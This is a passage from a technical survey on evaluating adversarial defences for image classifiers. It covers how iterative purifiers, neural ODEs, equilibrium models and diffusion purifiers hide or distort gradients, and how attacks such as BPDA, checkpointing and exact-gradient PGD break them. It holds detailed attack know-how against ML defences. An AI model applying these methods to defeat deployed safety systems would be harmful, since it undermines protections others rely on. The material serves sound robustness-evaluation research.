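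Ensembles whose members have very different weaknesses can mislead PGD even more. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to differ in this way, each of which resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. An attack that fooled only one network per image would have left roughly 58% accuracy. PGD on the expected loss left 43.36%, and ARC left 14.88%, so many images had perturbations that fooled more than one network.

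These results don't refute the theoretical case for random classifiers, which is that a better mixture exists, not that a particular training method will find it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from its case studies that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless it has a principled role. Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) still combine the two ideas in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. An evaluator of any defence that picks among classifiers should try to fool each member separately, then several together, and choose the perturbation that gives the lowest expected accuracy.

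## Iterative computation inside the defence

Some defences run an optimiser, an equation solver or a generative model many times before they classify an image. The gradient of the whole loop can be useless to an attacker even if every operation in it has a correct derivative. In other cases the gradient may be useful, but computing it takes more memory than the evaluator has. An evaluator has to tell these cases apart because each needs a different repair.

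### A loop as a deep network

Suppose each round of the loop turns an image $x_k$ into $x_{k+1}$, starting from the attacker's image $x_0$ and ending with the image $x_n$ that the classifier receives. When the evaluator unrolls the loop, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_0} L = J_0^{\top} J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{n-1}^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_n} L,$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of round $k$ at $x_k$.

If the image is a single number and every round multiplies differences by $a$, the gradient through $n$ rounds is $a^n$. In the earlier example of 100 rounds, this is about 0.000027 for $a = 0.9$ and 13,800 for $a = 1.1$. PGD can work with either value if it uses only the gradient's sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the shrinking gradient falls below the smallest normal number after 829 rounds, and the growing one overflows after 931. Some purifiers run for 1,500 rounds, which would exceed both limits.

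A growing gradient becomes misleading long before it overflows. If the slope of 13,800 held across a perturbation budget of 0.031, the output would change by more than 400, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The slope can therefore hold only for input changes of up to about 0.00007. In a real image, the gradient grows along some directions and shrinks along others. The directions where it grows dominate it, even though their slopes hold over the shortest distances.

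### Lost gradients and real contraction

A tiny gradient doesn't mean that the loop removes the attacker's change. Suppose a defence sharpens contrast by applying

$$s(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

to every pixel fifteen times. Values below 0.5 move towards 0, and values above 0.5 move towards 1. A pixel that starts at 0.48 ends up black, and the product of its fifteen slopes is below $10^{-65}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. Yet an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise the pixel to 0.511, and it then ends up white. BPDA with the identity finds this change easily if the loss rises with the output, because it keeps pushing the pixel upwards until it crosses 0.5.

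Now suppose each round moves every pixel a tenth of the way towards mid-grey. After 100 rounds, a change of 0.031 has shrunk to 0.0000008. The small gradient is correct here, because the loop does shrink differences. But it shrinks the differences between a picture of a dog and one of a truck by the same factor, so a classifier that magnifies its input enough to recognise the picture also restores the attack. The loop protects a classifier only if it shrinks the attacker's changes more than the differences between classes.

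*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses an exponent that measures how fast nearby inputs separate, and trains networks to keep it low. If each round multiplies the distance between nearby inputs by 0.9, the exponent is $\ln 0.9$, or about −0.105 per round. The exponent is a local measure, as noted in the paper. In the sharpening example, it is strongly negative at an input of 0.48, which is 0.02 from the value at which the output flips.

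The evaluator can distinguish a lost gradient from real contraction by running the loop on an image and on a copy that differs by an attack-sized step, using the same random numbers. If the output changes a lot although the gradient is almost zero, the gradient is lost. If the output hardly changes for steps in any direction tried, including directions from BPDA or a transfer attack, the loop may really contract. A memory problem is easier to recognise, because the program stops with an error and the same code works with fewer rounds.

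How much a finite-difference check reveals about a gradient depends on the direction of the step. *DRIFT* reports a median gradient norm of 1.67 for its defence, with 90% of values between 0.44 and 5.72, which rules out severe vanishing or explosion. It also compared the gradient with finite differences along random directions of length 1 and found mismatches of 0.001 to 0.01. But in a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a gradient with that norm has a typical slope of only $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.004$ along a random direction. If the mismatches are absolute differences, replacing the computed gradient with zero would have given similar ones. Stepping along the gradient's sign is a better test because the slope in that direction is far larger.

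### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the defences in the 2018 study relied on long loops. PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, using PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones. PixelDefend chooses the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one after another, so the unrolled network is extremely deep. The most probable value also changes in jumps, which shatters the gradient.

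The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$ with an ordinary classifier. It dismissed attacks through the whole defence because the gradients would vanish and the attacks would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN replaces the image with the closest one that a generator $G$ can produce. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the defence searches for the best list by gradient descent from several random starting points:

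$$g(x) = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|.$$

The defence's designers attacked it by unrolling this search. Even with no limit on distortion, their attack fooled the weakest version of the defence on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%, so the attack had clearly failed.

Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating the search by changing the variable. Suppose the attacker writes the image as $x' = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. Then

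$$\nabla_z L\big(f(g(h(z))), y\big) = \nabla_z L\big(f(h(z)), y\big) = J_h(z)^{\top} J_f^{\top}\, \nabla_f L.$$

The Jacobian of the loop has disappeared. For Defense-GAN the natural choice is $h = G$, because an ideal projection leaves the generator's own images alone. The attacker then minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance between fooling it and staying close to the original. Each step passes through the generator once, however long the defence's own search is.

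On MNIST, this attack found an adversarial example for every image, using 50,000 steps and less than a minute of computation per image. The changes had an average $\ell_2$ length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Restricting inputs to the generator's images therefore made the attack somewhat harder, but such images can still be adversarial.

These examples did not fool the real defence. Its search stops after a limited number of steps and can settle on a different $z$, so $g(G(z))$ is not exactly $G(z)$ and the derivation no longer holds. The defence replaces the adversarial image with another of the generator's images, which the classifier may label correctly.

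Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA. Accuracy was still 55% at an $\ell_2$ length of about 4. They don't specify the stand-in, but if it was the identity, it was probably a poor one. Near the generator's images, an ideal projection keeps only the part of a change that leads to another such image and discards the rest. Its Jacobian there is

$$P = J_G\,(J_G^{\top} J_G)^{-1} J_G^{\top},$$

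while the identity keeps everything. The random starting points add noise too. The 55% is therefore only an upper bound, and an attack that used $P$ in the backward pass might lower it.

### Checkpointing and a 1,500-step purifier

If the gradient is sound but too large to store, the evaluator can compute it exactly with less memory. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of every round until the backward pass. Checkpointing keeps very few of them:

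1. Run the loop forwards without recording what the derivatives need, and save only the image and the random noise at each round.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the final image.
3. Load the last saved image, rerun that round with the same noise, and multiply the gradient by the round's Jacobian.
4. Discard the round's intermediate results and repeat with the round before it.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation but used a constant amount of graphics memory. Ordinary backpropagation on a single CIFAR-10 image ran out of memory beyond 150 rounds. The saved images still accumulate, but 1,500 of them need only about 18 megabytes and can be kept in the computer's main memory.

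They used checkpointing to attack a purifier of the kind introduced in *Stochastic Security*. Each of its 1,500 rounds moves the image towards lower energy and adds noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \eta\,\xi_k.$$

The energy $U$ is a network trained to give realistic images low values, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\xi_k$ is Gaussian noise. *Stochastic Security* argued that a long run erases adversarial signals but usually preserves the class of the image. Because differentiating through the run seemed infeasible, the paper attacked the defence using BPDA with EOT, and the defence kept 54.9% accuracy.

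Du and colleagues retrained the energy network with smooth activation functions and tested it on 510 images at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Accuracy was 84.51% on clean images, 49.80% under BPDA with EOT, and 6.08% under an attack using the full gradient. Both attacks averaged over 20 draws per step, so the difference between their results came from the backward pass. After 1,500 rounds, the adversarial signal remained in most images.

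The smooth activations were necessary for this attack. The Jacobian of one round is

$$J_k = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, H_U(x_k),$$

where $H_U$ contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original network used leaky ReLU units, which are two straight lines joined at a corner, so its energy is made of flat pieces with no curvature. Then $H_U$ is zero almost everywhere, $J_k$ is the identity, and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. The purifier affects differences between images only through the corners, where the slope jumps, and the derivative misses those.

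Du and colleagues also compare their 6.08% for the smooth network with the original 54.9%, which came from a different network. The original network still scored 53.5% in their retest, and they leave non-smooth activations to future work. The smooth network's low score makes 53.5% hard to believe, but an evaluator would need to attack the original network to be sure. One way would be to use the original network in the forward pass and the smooth network's curvature in the backward pass.

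An attacker who lacks the computing resources for the full gradient may differentiate only the last few rounds. In a purifier, the attacker's image enters at the first round, so the attacker has to replace the omitted rounds with an approximation, usually the identity, which makes the attack partly BPDA. Detaching values inside a loop can also remove part of the gradient. *TARO* (2026) checked for this in its diffusion-based purifier and found that removing one such detachment lowered accuracy under attack only from 88.57% to 87.13%.

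### The adjoint method and neural ODEs

A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation, $dx/dt = v(x,t)$, in which $v$ is a network. A numerical solver follows the equation from time 0 to time $T$. The adjoint method finds the gradient $a(t) = \partial L/\partial x(t)$ by solving a second equation backwards from $T$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a.$$

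The adjoint method for neural ODEs saves memory by recomputing $x(t)$ backwards as it computes the gradient, instead of storing it. This would be exact without rounding errors, but if the forward process shrinks differences, running it backwards amplifies them. With $dx/dt = -x$ and $T = 10$, a rounding error of 0.0000001 grows 22,000-fold, to 0.002. In a nonlinear equation, the method then uses Jacobians from the wrong points. It also differentiates the ideal equation, whereas the deployed model takes finite solver steps. Backpropagating through the solver's actual steps, with checkpointing to limit memory use, avoids both errors.

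Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE with a proof of stability. For any tolerance on the output, small enough changes to the input keep the output within it, however long the equation runs. The proof doesn't show that this holds for changes as large as an attacker is allowed to make. They built one network entirely from such blocks (SONet) and another with a block only in the first layer (SOBlock), and trained both without adversarial examples. The table compares both networks, on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$, with a small network trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

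| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a margin loss. SPSA did far better against SOBlock than 1,000 steps of PGD, even with only 32 directions per estimate.

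Huang and colleagues attribute SOBlock's apparent robustness to solvers that adapt their step size to the input. With a larger base network, SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 71.20% with one adaptive solver but 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. A neural ODE without the stabilised design showed the same pattern, with 42.69% and 0%, so the stability proof can't explain the high scores.

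The adaptive solver may not be the whole explanation either. CW also backpropagates through the network, so the gradient can't have been useless. Both successful attacks used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy, so saturation of the cross-entropy loss could account for part of the difference. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each solver, so the comparison changed the weights as well as the gradient's path. Running PGD with a margin loss on one of the adaptive networks would help separate these causes.

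### Implicit differentiation and equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, at a fixed point $z^* = F(z^*, x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I - J_z)^{-1} J_x, \qquad \nabla_x L = J_x^{\top}\,(I - J_z^{\top})^{-1}\,\nabla_{z^*} L,$$

where $J_z$ and $J_x$ are the Jacobians of $F$ at the fixed point. The attacker solves one linear system and doesn't need to store the iterations. *DEFlow* (2026) states the conditions: $F$ must have continuous derivatives and $I - J_z$ must have an inverse. If $F$ is a contraction, repeated application is also sure to converge.

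The formula fails if the defence stops before reaching the fixed point. For example, $F(z,x) = 1.1z + x$ has a fixed point at $z^* = -10x$, so implicit differentiation gives a slope of −10. But iteration from $z = 0$ moves away from that point. After eight rounds the output is $11.4x$, with a slope of +11.4, so an attacker who uses the formula moves every pixel in the wrong direction.

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model whose solver ran for only eight iterations, and the solver's relative error never fell below 0.75. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.24% on clean images to 79.97% under ten steps of PGD with the implicit gradient. A gradient from unrolling a few extra steps after the solver's last state reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and Square Attack reduced it to 5.95%, so the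 unrolled gradient had missed adversarial examples on at least 31% of the images. Evaluators should log the relative error $\|F(z,x) - z\| / \|F(z,x)\|$ on attacked images, since a solver that converges on clean images may not converge on those.

Truncating the unrolled computation also distorts the gradient, even though the attacker's image enters at every iteration. In a scalar model with $F(z,x) = 0.9z + x$, the full slope is $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$, but differentiating only the last five iterations gives 4.1. In a real image, truncation underweights the directions that converge slowly, which can change the sign of a pixel's gradient.

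Attacks must also target the state that the defence uses. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that stops the solver early and classifies an intermediate state. With a model trained for 50 solver iterations, the defence kept 75.25% accuracy against an attack that used the gradient at the final state, but only 12.44% against one that used an estimated gradient at an intermediate state.

Some robustness remained when the solver converged and the defence averaged its intermediate states. The lowest accuracy Yang and colleagues found was 47.12% for an equilibrium model the size of a ResNet-18 and 51.70% for a larger one, compared with 48.51% and 52.19% for ordinary adversarially trained networks of similar sizes. The robustness probably came from adversarial training, because an equilibrium model trained without it had 0% accuracy under PGD. Ten-step PGD lowered the accuracy of both adversarially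 trained equilibrium models slightly more than AutoAttack did, so their scores may still be too high.

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) raises the same concern about earlier evaluations of equilibrium models that used approximate gradients. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) changed the model so that its gradient is exact. This should make the model easier to evaluate, but it doesn't make the model more robust.

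### Defences that optimise at test time

Other defences run an optimisation for each test image that adjusts either the image or the network before classification. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine of them on CIFAR-10. In the table, "static" means the same classifier without the test-time optimisation, and "cost" is the running time relative to that classifier. The perturbation budget is 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

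| What the defence does at test time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a neural ODE (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's activations (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction (Anti-Adversaries) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
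| Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the image look unattacked to a detector (AID-purifier) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural image structure with a contrastive loss | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with an energy-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

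The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the defence, for which the original paper reported 50%. Croce and colleagues conclude that four defences weakened a classifier that was already robust, but for three of them the difference is only one to two points on about 1,000 images, which is better evidence of no benefit than of harm. They describe the other defences' gains as minor, but the energy-based purifier's 33.7% is a large gain over zero. That figure may be an overestimate, since the attack took only ten steps.

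No single way of getting a gradient worked best. The purifier that makes two copies agree produces a series of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and BPDA with the identity would use the classifier's gradient only at the last. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over the series:

$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_k} L\big(f(x_k), y\big).$$

This attack pushes every intermediate image towards a wrong label, and it reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The reported accuracy of 51.02% came from a one-step attack on the static classifier.

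The original evaluation of the energy-based purifier used BPDA, although the defence did not require it. The loop had ten differentiable rounds, so Croce and colleagues backpropagated through them, averaging over 200 random draws per step. Accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%.

The activation-correcting defence runs an optimisation that its designers had argued was too difficult to differentiate. Croce and colleagues let the optimisation finish, treated the corrections as constants, and differentiated only the final classification. Accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5% under PGD and to 5.6% under APGD. For the defence that raises the loss summed over all classes, they computed the attack using five rounds of the loop instead of 20, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the full version.

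The Anti-Adversaries defence can be evaluated without computing gradients. It raises a classifier's confidence in its own prediction without changing the prediction, so it can't make the classifier more robust. Testing confirmed this: accuracy under a label-only attack was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

Transferring adversarial examples from the static classifier is a useful check on all these defences, but AutoAttack's standard code makes the result misleading. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so the evaluator tests the defence mostly on clean images. The contrastive defence had 67.0% accuracy on transferred AutoAttack examples, but 63.9% on transferred APGD examples when Croce and colleagues kept the worst point found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the static classifier.

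Attackers who know the defence are still a problem for newer work on test-time adaptation. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests its method against both EOT and transferred attacks, but it claims robustness only to black-box transfer and describes a fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

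## Diffusion purification, where all three problems meet

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to an image, removes the noise over many steps with a generative model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise makes the gradient vary from run to run. Differentiating through the many steps takes so much memory that evaluators have approximated the gradient or written special code to compute it, and some of that code has returned wrong gradients. Published scores for DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, range from 17% to over 70% on the same dataset with the same perturbation budget.

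### Noising, denoising and classifying

A diffusion model contains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that has learned to predict the noise in a noisy picture. In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed using such a model, trained only on clean images, as a defence. DiffPure classifies an image $x$ in three stages:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise $\xi$, giving $x_{t} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t}}\,\xi$.
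2. Predict the noise, remove a little of it, add a smaller amount of fresh noise $z_t$, and repeat until $t$ reaches 0.
3. Classify the resulting picture.

A single denoising step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are fixed constants and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the first $t$ values of $\alpha$.

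On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 noising steps, a tenth of the number that would turn the picture into pure noise. With the usual constants, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41/255 in ordinary pixel values, five times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change but leave the object recognisable, so that the diffusion model can then restore a natural-looking picture.

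The randomness comes from $\xi$ and every $z_t$. The computation is deep because each of the 100 steps runs a network with tens of layers. Every operation in the formula has a useful derivative, so the design doesn't shatter the gradient. But a gradient also counts as shattered when faulty code computes it incorrectly, and this has happened repeatedly in evaluations of diffusion purifiers.

### From 70.64% to 46.84%

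The original paper reported 70.64% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. It computed gradients by the adjoint method, whose accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker backpropagates through a version of the purifier with fewer steps and tests the resulting images on the full version. On a 40 GB GPU, they could backpropagate through at most 20 denoising steps.

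Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD on 512 images, averaging gradients over 20 random draws at each step (EOT). DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients, a difference of more than 27 points. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left accuracy at 63.60%. They therefore recommend evaluating diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, with direct backpropagation if memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise.

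They found a similar problem with SODEF, a neural ODE defence that Croce and colleagues had also re-evaluated. The underlying classifier had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise accuracy to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but accuracy was only 49.28% when the attack backpropagated directly, which showed that SODEF had weakened the classifier.

BPDA was no more reliable. It left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy and failed to reveal a flaw in GDMP, a purifier that uses guidance. This guidance moves the image slightly closer to the input at each denoising step to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on each of two measures of closeness.

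| Guidance in GDMP | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance seemed harmless under BPDA but greatly weakened the defence under the better attack, probably because pulling the image towards the input also restores the attacker's perturbation.

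Purification could also weaken a classifier that was already robust. Under PGD, one adversarially trained network had 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps, and 52.97% behind one with 200. The original DiffPure evaluation, which used adjoint gradients, had suggested that adversarial training and purification reinforced each other.

### How much the depth matters

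Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, blamed vanishing or exploding gradients for the failure of earlier attacks. The classification loss comes after thousands of layers, so they added further losses along the way:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ noising steps, $x'_t$ is the picture at the same noise level during denoising, $d$ is a distance, and $w(t)$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Raising this loss makes the model reconstruct the picture badly. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%.

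But Lee and Kim reached almost the same score without the extra losses. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) later ran DiffAttack and an ordinary attack with the same gradient code. When the defence took a majority vote over ten purifications, both attacks left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a transformer as the classifier, DiffAttack was weaker, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for the ordinary attack. They also report that the original DiffAttack evaluation still used the adjoint method on DiffPure. If so, the extra losses may have compensated for a bad gradient.

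A measurement by Yuezhang and Wei also suggests that the gradient doesn't vanish. They fixed the purifier's random numbers and found that a small random change to the image kept about 23% of its length after purification with 100 noising steps. A matrix and its transpose scale random vectors by the same root-mean-square factor, so a typical gradient should shrink about as much during backpropagation. This shrinkage averages a factor of 0.985 per step, which is far too mild to cause underflow.

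The number of steps also has little effect on robustness. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, using checkpointing to save memory. The standard version, with 100 random denoising steps, kept 45.83% accuracy, and a version that removed all the noise in a single deterministic step kept 41.41%. Using many steps is therefore mainly a memory problem, and the shortcuts evaluators took to avoid it have inflated robustness scores.

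### Faults in the gradient code

Kassis and colleagues examined these shortcuts and released a toolkit that computes exact gradients through purifiers. They describe five faults in earlier evaluations.

Most earlier attacks averaged only 10 to 20 draws per step. Kassis and colleagues varied the number of draws for one CIFAR-10 image, computed the gradient 20 times at each setting, and measured how much the results differed. The differences kept shrinking until about 64 draws. Standard attack code processes the draws one after another, which made large numbers impractical. Running 128 draws in parallel took about 53 seconds instead of an estimated 36 minutes.

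Another fault came from rounding. Checkpointing works only if each recomputed denoising step matches the original. A widely used solver library, torchsde, converts the time variable to a different number format. If the checkpointing code keeps the original format, rounding differences accumulate over the steps, and the backward pass calls the network with slightly different time values than the forward pass did. With DiffPure's settings, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient.

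An error of 100% doesn't establish Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one. A gradient of zero would also produce that error, while two perpendicular gradients of equal length would differ by 141%. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so the share of entries with the correct sign would be more informative. The test also used a single image, and Kassis and colleagues say only that several earlier evaluations probably relied on this library.

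The recomputed step may also use different random numbers. This matters if guidance depends on the noise, but not for plain DiffPure, where the noise $z_t$ is simply added and has no effect on the derivative once the code has loaded the saved picture $x_t$. In a related fault, the graphics library used a different convolution routine the second time, which changed the gradient by only 0.007%.

The fourth fault is a misuse of the surrogate process in the code for DiffHammer, an attack from 2024. Lee and Kim's method takes large steps in both directions, but the DiffHammer code took small steps forwards and then computed derivatives for large steps at the saved pictures. In tests with DiffHammer's settings, the resulting gradient differed from a correct surrogate's by about 100%. Combining the real defence forwards with an approximation backwards isn't wrong in itself, since BPDA does the same.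 The effect on measured accuracy was large. The DiffHammer study reported a worst-of-10 accuracy of 36.91% for DiffPure under ordinary PGD, whereas Kassis and colleagues found 17.19% under AutoAttack with exact gradients.

Kassis and colleagues checked their own code by confirming that every recomputed image exactly matched the original. This test catches mismatched times and random numbers. It misses the fifth fault, in which the code omits part of the gradient, but a finite-difference test with a fixed seed can catch it.

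### MimicDiffusion and the missing second derivative

In GDMP, the attacker's image is both the starting point for the noising and the target that guidance moves the picture towards at every step. Earlier attacks on GDMP followed the gradient only through the starting point and left out the gradient through guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included both, accuracy for a single purification was 19.53%, compared with Lee and Kim's 24.06%.

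For MimicDiffusion, the omission removed everything. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance, so the guidance path is the only one. To see why software loses it, take a single pixel and leave out the denoising. Let $z$ be the pixel's current value, $x$ the attacker's value, and $D = (z-x)^2$ the distance that guidance reduces. With a step size of 0.05, one step is

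$$z_{k+1} = z_k - 0.05\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial z} = z_k - 0.1\,(z_k - x) = 0.9\,z_k + 0.1\,x.$$

After 30 steps, the slope of the output with respect to $x$ is $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$, so the attacker controls the pixel almost completely. But each step contains a derivative, and the attack has to differentiate it again:

$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial x}\bigg|_{z_k} = -0.05\,\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial x\,\partial z} = 0.1.$$

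By default, automatic differentiation software doesn't record how it computed a derivative. The backward pass therefore treats $\partial D/\partial z$ as a constant, and the gradient with respect to $x$ comes out as zero. To repair the attack, the evaluator has to set the software to keep this record and then add up the contributions from all the steps.

The original MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradient and used 128 purifications for both the attack and the scoring. They found 2.73% worst-of-128 accuracy and 25.78% majority-vote accuracy. The drop to 2.73% partly reflects a harsher scoring rule. The majority-vote score is better evidence that the gradient was at fault, because voting usually helps the defence. With a larger classifier and the same 128 votes, MimicDiffusion, which had the highest published score of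 the three purifiers tested, had the lowest accuracy at 27.73%, compared with 32.81% for GDMP and 47.72% for DiffPure.

### Comparing the scores for DiffPure

The table lists evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. "Small" refers to the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and "large" to WideResNet-70-16. In the attack column, "200 × 20" means 200 attack steps with 20 random draws per step.

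| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Small | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Small | PGD, adjoint gradient | One purification | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Small | AutoAttack, surrogate gradient | One purification | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Small | PGD, surrogate gradient, 200 × 20 | One purification | 46.84% |
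| Kang and colleagues | Small | DiffAttack | One purification | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues | Large | PGD, exact gradient, 200 × 20 | One purification | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Small | AutoAttack, exact gradient, 10 × 128 | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Large | AutoAttack, exact gradient, 20 × 10 | All 20 purifications of the final image | 35.16% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Large | AutoAttack, exact gradient, up to 100 × 10 | All 10 purifications at every attack step | 17.19% |
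| Kassis and colleagues | Large | AutoAttack, exact gradient, up to 100 × 10 | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.45% |

These scores don't fall steadily. *DiffBreak*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports 48.05%, slightly above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim found two years earlier. Its comparison table lists Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, apparently their mean plus one standard deviation, which makes the new attack look slightly stronger. Neither difference is meaningful, because a score near 48% on 256 images has a standard error of about three points. The new attack used only ten steps, though, compared with 200 for Lee and Kim.

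Under equal conditions, exact gradients work modestly better than surrogate ones. Against a majority vote of ten with the large classifier, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones. The difference is only 11 images out of 256, though Kassis and colleagues call it unequivocal proof.

The 17.19% calls for even more caution, because it comes from a stricter test than the usual worst-of-10 accuracy on a finished image. The attack purified the current image ten times at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first error, so the defence may have had to classify 1,000 purified copies correctly. If each copy had a 0.3% chance of a wrong label, the image would count as broken 95% of the time. When Kassis and colleagues purified only the final image, 20 times, accuracy was 35.16%, although that attack also ran for fewer steps. The lower figure is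 relevant if an attacker can keep submitting new versions of the image without penalty.

Some of those errors would occur without an attack. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure classified clean images correctly in 90.98% of purifications on average, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly in all ten. *DiffBreak* lists its worst-of-10 score beside a clean accuracy of 89.06%, which is the figure for a single purification. A clean score under the same worst-of-10 rule would be a fairer baseline.

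Voting over multiple purified copies of an image recovers some accuracy but takes longer. With one copy, DiffPure's accuracy was 35.16% and purifying an image took 5.3 seconds. Ten copies raised accuracy to 39.45% and took 6.5 seconds, and 128 copies raised it to 47.72% and took 26.5 seconds.

### Why purifiers resist at all

Even with correct gradients, DiffPure classifies a sizeable share of attacked images correctly within the 8/255 budget. Researchers disagree about the reason.

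*DiffHammer* (Wang et al.) argues that different random paths through the purifier have different weaknesses. It separates the largest group of paths that a single perturbation can fool from the rest. EOT averages the gradients of all the paths, so paths outside that group can pull the attack in directions that don't help. This also happened with the randomised ensemble in which maximising the average loss led to a perturbation that fooled neither classifier.

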